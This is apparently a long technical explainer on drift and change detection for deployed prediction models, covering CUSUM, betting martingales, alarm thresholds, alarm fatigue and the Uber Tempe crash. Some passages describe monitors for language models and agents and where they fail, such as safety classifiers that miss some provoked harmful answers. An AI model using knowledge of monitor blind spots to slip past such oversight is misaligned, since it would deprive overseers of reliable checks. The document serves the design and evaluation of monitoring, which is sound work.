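Dividing by the constant δ leaves x − k, where k = δ/2. Engineers therefore set k to 0.5 to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

The formula includes the maximum because nobody knows in advance when the change will begin. S(t) is the largest sum of x − k over any run of predictions ending at t, or zero if all those sums are negative. Once the total falls below zero, including the older predictions would only lower later sums, so the detector drops them.

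Here is a short series with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Prediction | x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.2 (alarm) |

The isolated error of 3.2 raises S to only 2.7, and two good predictions bring it back to zero. The six modest errors that follow trigger the alarm. A limit of 3 on each residual would have flagged prediction 2 and missed the run. A single error with x above 5.5 still triggers the cumulative sum at once.

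This version detects only increases, which is enough for an ADE because a decrease is not a concern. For a signed residual, such as a position error that may be to the left or right, engineers run a second sum on −x to detect decreases.

### False alarms and delay

The mean time between false alarms is the average number of predictions until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of predictions between the change and the alarm. This delay depends on how high S already was when the change came, so Guo and Su use the average delay for the moment of change and preceding history that make it longest.

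For normal, independent residuals, a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both numbers:

average predictions until an alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the mean of x minus k, and b is h + 1.166. Textbooks often suggest k = 0.5 and h = 5. With these values, the formula gives 938 predictions when there is no change (Δ = −0.5) and 10.3 after a rise of one standard deviation (Δ = +0.5).

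In a factory that measures one part an hour, 938 measurements last 39 days. In a car that makes ten predictions a second they last 94 seconds, which means 38 false alarms an hour. A second sum for decreases would shorten the interval to 47 seconds. The usual setting is therefore far too sensitive for the car, but raising h costs surprisingly little:

| Threshold h | Mean time between false alarms | Delay after a rise of one standard deviation |
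|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 seconds | 1.0 s |
| 8.6 | about 1 hour | 1.8 s |
| 15.5 | about 1,000 hours | 3.1 s |

As h increases, the time between false alarms grows exponentially, but the detection delay grows only linearly. These figures are for one tracked road user, so a car that tracks ten independently will have false alarms ten times as often.

### Errors that switch between modes

The calculation also requires that ordinary errors keep the same distribution, and on real roads they don't. Guo and Su give the example of a drive from a busy city centre to an airport. Pedestrians and stop-and-go traffic make prediction difficult at first, and then the car joins a highway where the same predictor does well. A threshold suited to the highway would make the monitor raise alarms throughout the city, while one suited to the city would make it slow to detect a failing predictor on the highway.

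They examined the errors of two path predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, on three datasets of recorded traffic: NGSIM from American highways, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and ApolloScape from Beijing. For every combination of predictor and dataset, the errors formed a low-error mode and a high-error mode. The high-error mode's share of errors ranged from 5.9% (GRIP++ on NGSIM) to 42.3% (FQA on ApolloScape). In the example they plot, the number of road users and their speeds barely changed when the errors switched modes, so simple facts about the scene would not have identified the mode.

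The mode-aware CUSUM keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. When a new error e arrives, the detector first picks the mode m with the higher value of its usual share multiplied by its density f_m(e). It then updates that mode's threshold using the spread of the mode's 50 most recent errors. Finally, it adds ln(g(e)/f_m(e)) to the mode's sum and raises an alarm if the sum reaches the threshold.

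Guo and Su compared a mode-aware CUSUM with an ordinary one on simulated error streams. When each mode tended to persist, the mode-aware version reduced the mean detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 predictions and increased the mean number of predictions between false alarms from about 1,200 to 2,200. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8, as one would expect. At ten predictions a second, even the mode-aware version would raise a false alarm every 3.7 minutes on average.

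Precision was also low. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all detection rates, rose from 0.05 to 0.11 for GRIP++ and from 0.08 to 0.20 for FQA. Both values more than doubled, but most alarms would still be false.

The tests were also easier for the detector than real driving would be. Guo and Su created each change by altering recorded vehicle tracks from a known moment to mislead the predictor, while keeping the driving plausible. Most of their results assume that the detector is given the distribution of errors after the change, which engineers rarely know. Without it, the detection delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 predictions. The detector also infers the mode from the error itself, so if the predictor fails on an empty highway, the detector may assign the large errors to the high-error mode, where they are less unusual.

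*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), by the same two researchers, also models the switching between modes. The probability of changing mode from one step to the next was 0.15 for cars following each other on a highway and 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. The new detector examines pairs of successive errors, so it can react to a change in the pattern of switching even if each error looks ordinary by itself. It takes errors in blocks of 50, measures how far the pairs in each block differ from those in the training data, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the rest to a cumulative sum. It does not require the distribution after the change.

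The test changes were again artificial. They moved vehicles by half a metre on average, which increased the predictors' average ADE from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. At comparable false-alarm levels, the detector detected changes with 15% to 35% less delay than the best earlier sequential method. But with the threshold set to catch 95% of the altered cases, it also flagged 24% of the unaltered ones on highways and 39% in dense city traffic, compared with 36% and 51% for the mode-aware CUSUM.

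The absolute delays are harder to interpret. Several comparisons give the mean time between false alarms as "≈ 2" with no unit. The reported average delays are about 17 steps, although a detector that updates only once every 50 errors could take that long or longer to react to a change at the start of a block. In a test where the form of the change was not specified to the detectors in advance, a CUSUM that assumed a minimum increase in error did as well as the new method, with a delay of 16.4 steps against 16.7.

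### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A test martingale accumulates evidence without a model of the errors. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, at every prediction, that something has changed. The bets depend on the conformal p-value, which is small when few calibration scores are as high as the new one. A simple rule multiplies the gambler's money by

0.5 / √p

If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the multiplier averages 1. The game is then fair and the gambler can get rich only by luck, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

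A p-value of 0.001 multiplies the gambler's money by 15.8. If the next eight p-values are all 0.5, each multiplies it by 0.71, and the gambler is back to about the starting amount. A p-value of 0.1 is unremarkable and multiplies the money by only 1.58, but eleven of them in a row turn 1 unit into 154.

Ville's inequality turns the fortune into an alarm rule. In a fair game,

P(the money ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

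To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches c. Stopping cannot make a fair game profitable, so the average final amount is at most 1. If the gambler reaches c with probability q, the average is at least q × c, so q is at most 1/c. With a limit of 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

The bound applies to one continuous stream. A fleet that starts a fresh bet on each of its 10,000 daily drives could average up to 100 false alarms a day.

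A CUSUM instead aims for a long mean time between false alarms. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) note in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if this mean is finite. A false alarm can still come early when the mean is long, because a few very long runs can pull up the average.

### Changes that come late

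Bounding the probability of ever raising a false alarm can delay detection, because the gambler usually loses money while nothing is wrong. With the rule above, the logarithm of the money falls by 0.19 per prediction on average, so after a minute about 10⁻⁵⁰ units remain. If a fault appears after an hour and every p-value drops to 0.1, the gambler needs about 15,000 predictions, or 25 minutes, to win back the losses and reach 100.

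Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that standard conformal martingales can have this problem, with delays that grow in proportion to the time before the change. They fix this by splitting the initial unit into many small stakes and starting a new bet with one of them at each prediction, so a bet that starts just as the fault appears has no earlier losses to recover. The total stake is still 1, so Ville's bound still applies.

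In the example, the stakes used in one simulation would leave only about a millionth of a unit for a bet beginning after an hour. That bet would still bring the total to 100 in about 41 predictions, or four seconds.

They also prove that a version of the method is the best possible for late changes. If the change comes after T observations, its delay is approximately

ln(T) / D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(g/f) after the change. No detector with the same protection against false alarms can do better as T becomes very large. If the engineers limit the mean time between false alarms instead, the delay is about the logarithm of that time divided by D. In a simulated shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted bets were about 350 times faster than a standard martingale for the latest change tested. The theory assumes independent observations, which a moving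 car does not provide.

### Changes that do no harm

A martingale can detect a change that does not affect safety. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that predicts sepsis risk. If a hospital begins to admit younger patients, the inputs change, but the predictions may become more accurate because sepsis is rarer and easier to predict in that group. A standard martingale might still raise an alarm.

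WATCH runs two martingales. The first tests only the inputs for a change. The second tests the predictions against the calibration cases, which it reweights to resemble the new patients once the first detects a change. If the second still raises an alarm after the reweighting, the shift in inputs is too extreme to correct. If it raises an alarm when the first has not, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, for example because a new microbe is making children seriously ill.

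Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift into medical spending data after 500 of 3,000 cases. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. In an image test, WATCH tolerated slight changes in brightness but raised an alarm when most images were severely altered.

WATCH was also tested on harmful changes in three datasets. When the chance of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, it took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change, while an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly took 537, 603 and 803. The advantage mostly disappeared when both methods were set to average 20,000 cases between false alarms. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the earlier method took 111, 154 and 193.

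The guarantee holds only if the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their central theorem after publication, because their original proof lacked a condition. The condition is that new cases may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Hospital admissions might roughly satisfy it, but successive positions of a truck do not.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

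Dependence between successive observations matters less if the hypothesis already describes how each step follows from the last. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting method to such a case. A barrier certificate is a function B of a robot's state that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the robot would be unsafe. Its average value must also never rise from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions and starts at 0.02, the chance that the robot ever becomes unsafe is at most 2%.

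When engineers learn B from data, it may fail to meet the third condition in a new environment. At each step the monitor therefore multiplies its money by

1 + λ × (new value of B − old value of B)

The method sets the stake λ using only earlier steps, and increases it when B has recently tended to rise. It caps λ at 1 divided by the current value of B, so the money never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, the multiplier averages at most 1 given all earlier steps, so Ville's inequality applies. The method needs no calibration set, and the steps need not be independent.

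Cao and colleagues restart the bet for each episode, so the false-alarm limit applies to each episode separately. To cover N episodes together, engineers can divide the limit by N, but alarms then take longer to trigger. The monitor can also use a lower threshold early in an episode to warn sooner, but this raises the bound on false alarms, from 5% to about 14% with the early-warning setting in their experiments.

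An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the observed motion. It does not predict an accident, and a robot can approach danger without triggering an alarm. But Cao and colleagues found that combining the monitor with a predefined intervention reduced unsafe runs by a robot with a learned vision-language-action policy. Monitoring took 0.43 ms per step.

### Where the guarantees break down

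Successive path errors are almost bound to be dependent, because two ADEs computed a tenth of a second apart share 29 of their 30 observed positions. A single swerve therefore makes dozens of successive errors large. In an extreme case, each error might repeat ten times before changing. Any x above 1 would then add more than 5 to the cumulative sum within a second. Since 16% of ordinary errors exceed 1, the CUSUM with h = 5 would raise a false alarm about every six seconds instead of every 94. Engineers can reduce the problem by using fewer, more widely spaced errors, or by finding h from long recordings of uneventful driving instead of a formula.

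Many monitors also compare every prediction with one fixed calibration set, which may be slightly unrepresentative. The gambler then repeats the same slightly unfair game. If the multiplier averages 1.01 instead of 1, the expected fortune after 1,000 predictions is about 21,000 units, and the proof of Ville's bound fails.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitors the scores of four classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. One monitor uses a martingale with a fixed set of 500 reference scores, and Leong concedes that there is no proof its false-alarm bound holds. The monitor raised a false alarm in at most 1% of the test streams that contained no change, but Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores, so the result cannot show whether the set is representative.

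A simulation tested a related betting method with a 5% limit and streams of 500 scores. False alarms occurred in 0.0% to 0.8% of streams when the test used the true average score, and in 1.0% to 4.5% when it used an average estimated from 500 scores. The estimation error accumulates over longer streams, and a car produces 500 predictions in 50 seconds.

One remedy is to add each new score to the reference set, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas do. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are then independent and Ville's bound holds. But after a change, the new scores also enter the reference set, so the fault looks more normal the longer it lasts.

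A reference set can also be too narrow. Leong used a sliding window to compare recent scores with reference scores, and measured how often this raised an alarm on harmless prompts. The false-alarm rate was 4.3% on the kind of prompts used for calibration and 23.4% on a mixture that included code and creative writing. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. With a CUSUM, one run on the mixture produced false alarms in every stream, while another produced hardly any more than before. Leong did not resolve this conflict. A path monitor calibrated only on highways would probably also raise too many false alarms in a city.

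Betting tests are not necessarily faster than simpler methods. In Leong's first comparison, a betting test detected a gradual, partial change in all ten streams and a sliding window detected it in four, but the betting test used 500 reference scores and the window only 100. When both used 500, the window also detected the change in all ten streams, taking 72 steps on average compared with 123 for the betting test. Leong withdrew the original claim.

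Cumulative sums (CUSUM) did better than the sliding window on weak, persistent changes. In a simulation where 12% of scores came from a changed distribution, a CUSUM took 88 steps to detect the change. The sliding window took 1,421 steps and detected the change in only 55% of streams.

Detectors that use prediction errors also have to wait three seconds for each path's full ADE. With h = 8.6, the CUSUM then needs another 1.8 seconds, so the alarm comes 4.8 seconds after the predictor began to fail. At 50 km/h, the car has travelled 67 m by then. A hospital may have to wait days to learn whether a patient developed sepsis. These detectors therefore suit faults that persist, such as a misaligned camera or a bad software release, and would be too late for one wrong prediction about a bus.

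The car can shorten the wait by using only the first second of each path, but it then misses errors that appear later. It can avoid the wait by accumulating scores that are available when the prediction is made, such as disagreement with the radar. A change in those scores does not prove that the predictions have become less accurate. Leong's tests have the same limitation, because they added mostly harmful prompts to harmless traffic and measured how quickly the scores changed, without checking whether the classifiers made more mistakes.

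## Setting the threshold and deciding what an alarm triggers

A threshold that works well for one response to an alarm can be useless for another. A false alarm does almost no harm if it only saves a recording, but it can cause a collision if it makes a car brake hard. Engineers therefore have to know how rare hazardous errors are and what each alarm will trigger before they choose a threshold.

### Base rates

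Suppose 1 prediction in 10,000 is a hazardous error, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million predictions, it produces these counts:

| | Hazardous error | Acceptable prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real errors, so precision is 0.94%. Catching all 100 errors would raise precision only to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

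The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a hazardous error are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 95 here. The odds become about 1 to 105. For an alarm to be right more often than wrong, the detection rate would have to be more than 9,999 times the false-alarm rate.

Engineers multiply the false-alarm rate by the number of acceptable predictions per hour to get the number of false alarms per hour. The car makes 36,000 predictions an hour for one road user, so a 1% rate produces about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of about 0.003%. A single swerve can trigger dozens of alarms in a row, so engineers can count alarms within a few seconds of each other as one episode.

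Hospital monitoring has the same problem. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs* (2025) covers 1,529 ward patients, of whom 68 died, needed emergency surgery or went to intensive care. A risk score was at alarm level in only 0.5% of the 10 million minutes recorded, but that is still almost six minutes per patient per day, or nearly three hours a day on a ward of 30. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (2026) reports a precision of at most 21% at the best thresholds for a model that predicts sepsis in long-stay intensive-care patients.

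One way to set the threshold is to start from the number of alarms staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores every patient six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of them trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If staff will accept only two, at most 1.7% of scores may trigger one. Staff can also require that at least one alert in three be worth acting on. Adjusting the threshold is enough to keep alerts within the budget, but if the score predicts poorly, there may be no threshold that meets the second requirement.

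### The cost rule

An alert budget limits the workload without weighing it against the harm from missed errors. The cost rule does both. Let q be the probability that a prediction is a hazardous error, given its anomaly score. C_false is the cost of responding to an acceptable prediction. C_miss is the extra harm that results when the system fails to respond to a hazardous error. The expected costs are

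with an alarm: (1 − q) × C_false

without an alarm: q × C_miss

The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − q) × C_false is less than q × C_miss, which rearranges to

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If slowing down unnecessarily causes 1 unit of harm and slowing down for a hazardous error prevents 999 units on average, the car should slow down whenever q exceeds 0.1%. The monitor in the table has a precision of 0.94%, so slowing down for its alarms prevents more harm than it causes on average, even though 99% of them are false.

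The rule uses q, the probability that a prediction is a hazardous error, which is different from an anomaly score or a conformal p-value. Engineers can estimate q by grouping past predictions with similar scores and counting how many turned out to be hazardous errors. Around a threshold of 0.1%, they would find only about one error per thousand predictions, so they need a lot of labelled data. The estimate also depends on the base rate. Suppose hazardous errors become ten times as common in heavy rain, but the distribution of scores among errors stays the same, as does the distribution among other predictions. The odds of a hazardous error then rise about tenfold at every score, so the car should respond at lower scores than it does in dry weather.

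### Several thresholds on one score

Both costs depend on the response that an alarm triggers. The table gives invented costs for three responses. Each response includes the ones above it, and its figures are only the costs it adds to the previous one.

| Response | Added cost if the prediction is acceptable | Added harm prevented if it is a hazardous error | Respond when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
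| Record the case | 0.001 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Slow down | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Brake to a stop | 49 | 400 | 10.9% |

Braking to a stop prevents more harm than slowing down, but it needs much stronger evidence because a false alarm has much worse consequences. Those consequences also depend on the situation. An unnecessary stop is a nuisance in a car park but can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

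Handing control to a driver helps only if the driver can take over before the danger arrives. Asking a remote assistant works only when the car can wait for an answer, and the assistant may be wrong, as one was in Austin.

Hospitals have a similar range of responses. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes pop-ups that clinicians must acknowledge, scores on a dashboard, lists of high-risk patients, links to recommended treatment orders, and messages that summon a team. A pop-up interrupts clinicians, so it needs a higher threshold than a dashboard entry, which they may overlook.

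A threshold can also include a waiting time. *Heart Failure Alert Duration and Time at Risk of Heart Failure* (2025) tests this on a risk score from remote monitoring. By default, both moderate and high scores triggered an alert. The alternative still triggered an alert immediately for high scores, but only triggered one for a moderate score if it lasted more than 15 days. Alerts fell from 166 to 111 and precision rose from 18% to 24%, but the number of missed events rose from one to four out of 31. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed event causes. The figures are rough because there were so few events.

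Small changes in settings can greatly change the number of alarms. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* (2022) estimated how often home monitors would sound for 20 infants with lung disease. An alarm set at 90% blood oxygen with no delay would sound a median of 23 times in eight hours. With a limit of 80% and a delay of 15 seconds, the median would be below one. Those counts alone cannot justify the looser setting, because they do not include the dangerous drops in oxygen it would miss.

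### Limiting errors over a whole run

When engineers cannot put a number on how bad each error is, they can set a limit on false alarms or on misses. A limit per prediction is hard to interpret because a long drive contains so many predictions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) sets the limit for a language model's complete output. A second model reads the output as it grows and, after each step, estimates the probability s that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time s falls below a threshold λ, so low values of s indicate danger here.

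A safe output causes a false alarm if any of its scores falls below λ. Only its lowest score matters, so the whole output can count as one case:

false-alarm risk = P(lowest s < λ, given that the output is safe)

To keep this risk at or below ε, engineers collect n safe outputs and choose the highest λ for which

(number of safe outputs that raise an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, at most nine may raise an alarm, because (9 + 1) / 200 = 5%. Like the conformal guarantee, this bound holds on average over calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues' stricter version, set to hold for 95% of calibration sets, allows only three alarms.

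To limit missed detections, engineers calibrate on unsafe outputs instead. They put the number of unsafe outputs that never raise an alarm into the same formula and choose the *lowest* λ that satisfies it. If no single threshold meets both limits, a system could record the cases that fall between the two thresholds or refer them to a person.

For a car, one case would be a whole drive, which avoids the problem of dependence between successive predictions. But a threshold calibrated on 20-minute drives will cause more false alarms on two-hour drives. If one drive in 1,000 contains a hazardous error and 5% of the others raise a false alarm, there will still be about 50 false alarms for every true one.

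Schirmer and colleagues count an unsafe output as detected even if the alarm comes at the last step. That may be acceptable for a mathematical solution that nobody has used yet. In a car, an alarm after the collision is too late, so engineers should count a detection only when the alarm leaves enough time to respond, as Feldman and colleagues did for test pilots.

In tests on mathematical problems, the simple threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limits and typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complex method based on betting caught more of them but flagged them later. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With a false-alarm limit of around 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when the score came from a separate model trained to check the reasoning, but only about half when it used the language model's own confidence.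 On attempts to provoke harmful answers, a general-purpose safety classifier caught less than 80% of harmful conversations at every limit tested.

### Whether responding helps

An accurate monitor can still do harm if it triggers a bad response. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A second model predicted whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of questions correctly without these interventions and at most 38.5% with them. GLM-4.7's accuracy fell by 0 to 4 percentage points.

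Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing tasks that succeed with the intervention, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. If the agent fails a share p of tasks without help, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps if p exceeds d / (r + d), where disruption (d) is the harm from intervening and recovery (r) is the benefit. This is the cost rule applied to a whole task.

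They recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 tasks. In a simulated household, one agent failed about 89% of tasks, with a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the intervention looked worthwhile. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The pilot correctly predicted an improvement, but its estimate of the disruption rate was rough because it included only about five successes.

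The probability of failure may also be the wrong quantity to set a threshold on. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly returned an agent to the same point in a task and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The risk score did not distinguish tasks that could still be rescued from those that could not.

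Recalibrating a score doesn't solve this, because it changes the numbers without changing their order. In one test, recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions. Training the same kind of model, with the same inputs, to predict the value of handing over instead of the risk of failure reduced the average loss compared with the best option from 0.513 to 0.094.

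Zhang and colleagues then tested a related controller on 300 new tasks, where it could hand over to a stronger model when needed. It handed over in 35% of tasks, compared with 48% for a controller based on failure risk, and the success rate rose from 37% to 45%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. The method needs an environment that engineers can restart from the same point, so for a car they would have to use a simulator.

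### RESCUE: the value of stopping a robot

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, October 2026) reports such a test on simulated robot arms. Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the arms from camera images and written instructions. The researchers recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the robot and its model every eight or ten steps. They then restarted the simulation from these states 128,340 times. The robot continued directly in some restarts, and in others it first followed a recovery script that made it pause, sometimes lower and open its gripper, and pull back.

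A saved state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from it was at least 50%. The main test of OpenVLA-OFT used altered versions of standard tasks. Of the 66 runs that failed, only 14 contained a state that was recoverable by continuing, while 33 contained one that was recoverable with the recovery script. The last recoverable state typically came at step 44 of 220 for continuing and step 64 for the script. One of the monitors raised its alarm at step 133 on average, long after most of these opportunities had passed. In a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, the script did worse than continuing, with a recoverable state in 43 of 51 failures rather than 50.

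The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset it and try again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of a reset at 1 and priced time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only time. Stopping a run that would have succeeded costs a reset and a new attempt. Stopping on alarms is worthwhile if the false-alarm rate, measured per successful run, is below

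f* = [p / (1 − p)] × saving per failure / cost per false alarm

where p is the share of runs that fail and

saving per failure = detection rate × c × (length of a failed run − time of the alarm)

cost per false alarm = 1 + c × (time of the false alarm − normal length of that run) + C_never

Here c is the cost of one step, and C_never is the average cost of completing a task without ever intervening. Engineers can take the times and rates from ordinary logs.

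One monitor counts how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks. For OpenVLA-OFT, 13.72% of runs failed, so p / (1 − p) is 0.159. The monitor caught 87.9% of the failures, at step 133 of 220 on average. With c at 0.1 / 97, the saving per failure is 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 ≈ 0.079. False alarms came at step 61.9 in runs that would have finished at step 116, and C_never was 0.297, so each false alarm cost about 1.24. The break-even rate is therefore

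0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The engineers set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. Using the monitor increased the cost of each completed task by 0.084, or 28%.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. Stopping a failed run early saves little, because a complete failed run of 220 steps carries a time penalty of only 0.23, while each false alarm carries a penalty more than five times as large.

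Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared this test with the usual ways of judging monitors. They evaluated 15 combinations of five kinds of monitor and several sets of runs. They judged each combination on five measures of detection and timing, and 61 of the 75 results were favourable. But in none of the 15 combinations did using the monitor lead to smaller losses than never intervening.

These totals overstate the amount of independent evidence because the measures and the sets of runs overlap. Some favourable verdicts were also too easy to obtain. Every failed run lasted exactly 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers compared only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the lack-of-progress monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

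Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset made the added losses 3 to 13 times smaller, but no monitor clearly beat never intervening on the two main sets of runs. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise losses directly, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on new runs in five of eight cases. Monitoring was better than never intervening in some tests where failures were more common. In one, 34% of runs failed, and a monitor that used the model's internal features reduced the loss per task by 0.043.

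*RESCUE*'s cost model leaves out accidents. All the failures were runs that timed out without damage or injury. The researchers also chose the costs themselves and tested no real robots. If each failure also caused damage worth 0.6 of a reset, and the alarms always came in time to prevent it, the lack-of-progress monitor would break even at its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%. *RESCUE* is therefore good evidence that detection scores do not establish a monitor's value, but weak evidence against monitoring robots that can injure people.

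### People as responders

When an alarm alerts a person, its usefulness depends on whether that person acts on it. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate from 90% to 95%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of alarms that staff act on from 90% to 70%. The share of hazardous errors that get a response then falls from 81% to 66.5%. The harm from a false alarm therefore includes its effect on how people treat later alarms.

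Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff hear many alarms. According to *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), monitors in three Swedish emergency departments produced 396,011 alarms in two months, or 10 to 18 per nurse per hour. About 85% were technical alarms rather than warnings about a patient's condition. An alarm is actionable if someone should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, and *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) cites research in which 85% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant.

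Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after too many such alarms. In the Swedish departments, staff typically confirmed the most urgent alarms within 11 seconds and the less urgent ones within 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm the most urgent alarms and about 21 seconds longer to confirm the others. They apparently kept responding quickly to the most urgent alarms, which supports giving alarms different priorities. The hours with more alarms may also have been busier in other ways, so the alarms may not have caused the whole delay.

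Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies, which they included regardless of quality. One study reported 150 to 400 alarms a day, most of them false, and 93% of its nurses said that alarm fatigue led them to silence or ignore alarms. The review also describes patients who died after nurses failed to respond to low heart rate alarms, or after someone had switched off the alarms or the monitor. These cases show that missing a true alarm can be fatal, but not how often this happens.

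Staff also change monitor settings to reduce the noise. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) reports that researchers saw nurses on a children's ward move alarm limits to extreme values or turn alarms off. If an engineer sets a threshold too low, users may raise it until it catches almost nothing.

People sometimes have good reason not to respond to an alarm, so the share of ignored alarms doesn't measure missed emergencies. Researchers watched nine nurses on a children's ward for 61 hours, and the nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms*. The most common reason was a reassuring situation, such as a medical team already in the room.

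Predictive software has the same difficulty. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts from decision-support systems. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and measured everything at one time, so it cannot show that the number of alerts caused the difference. Self-reports are common in this field. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) lists 27 methods for measuring alarm fatigue, of which 16 are questionnaires and similar scales and only six use observation or direct measurement.

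Training improves responses to alarms somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) classifies a response as ineffective if the nurse silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without investigating, or responded late. The share of ineffective responses fell from 61% to 53% after nurses received an alarm-management manual. Most responses were still ineffective, so training cannot replace a better threshold.

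### Uber's delayed braking in Tempe

A designer who fears false alarms can also delay the response. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This account comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

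Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the car gave no alert when the suppression began.

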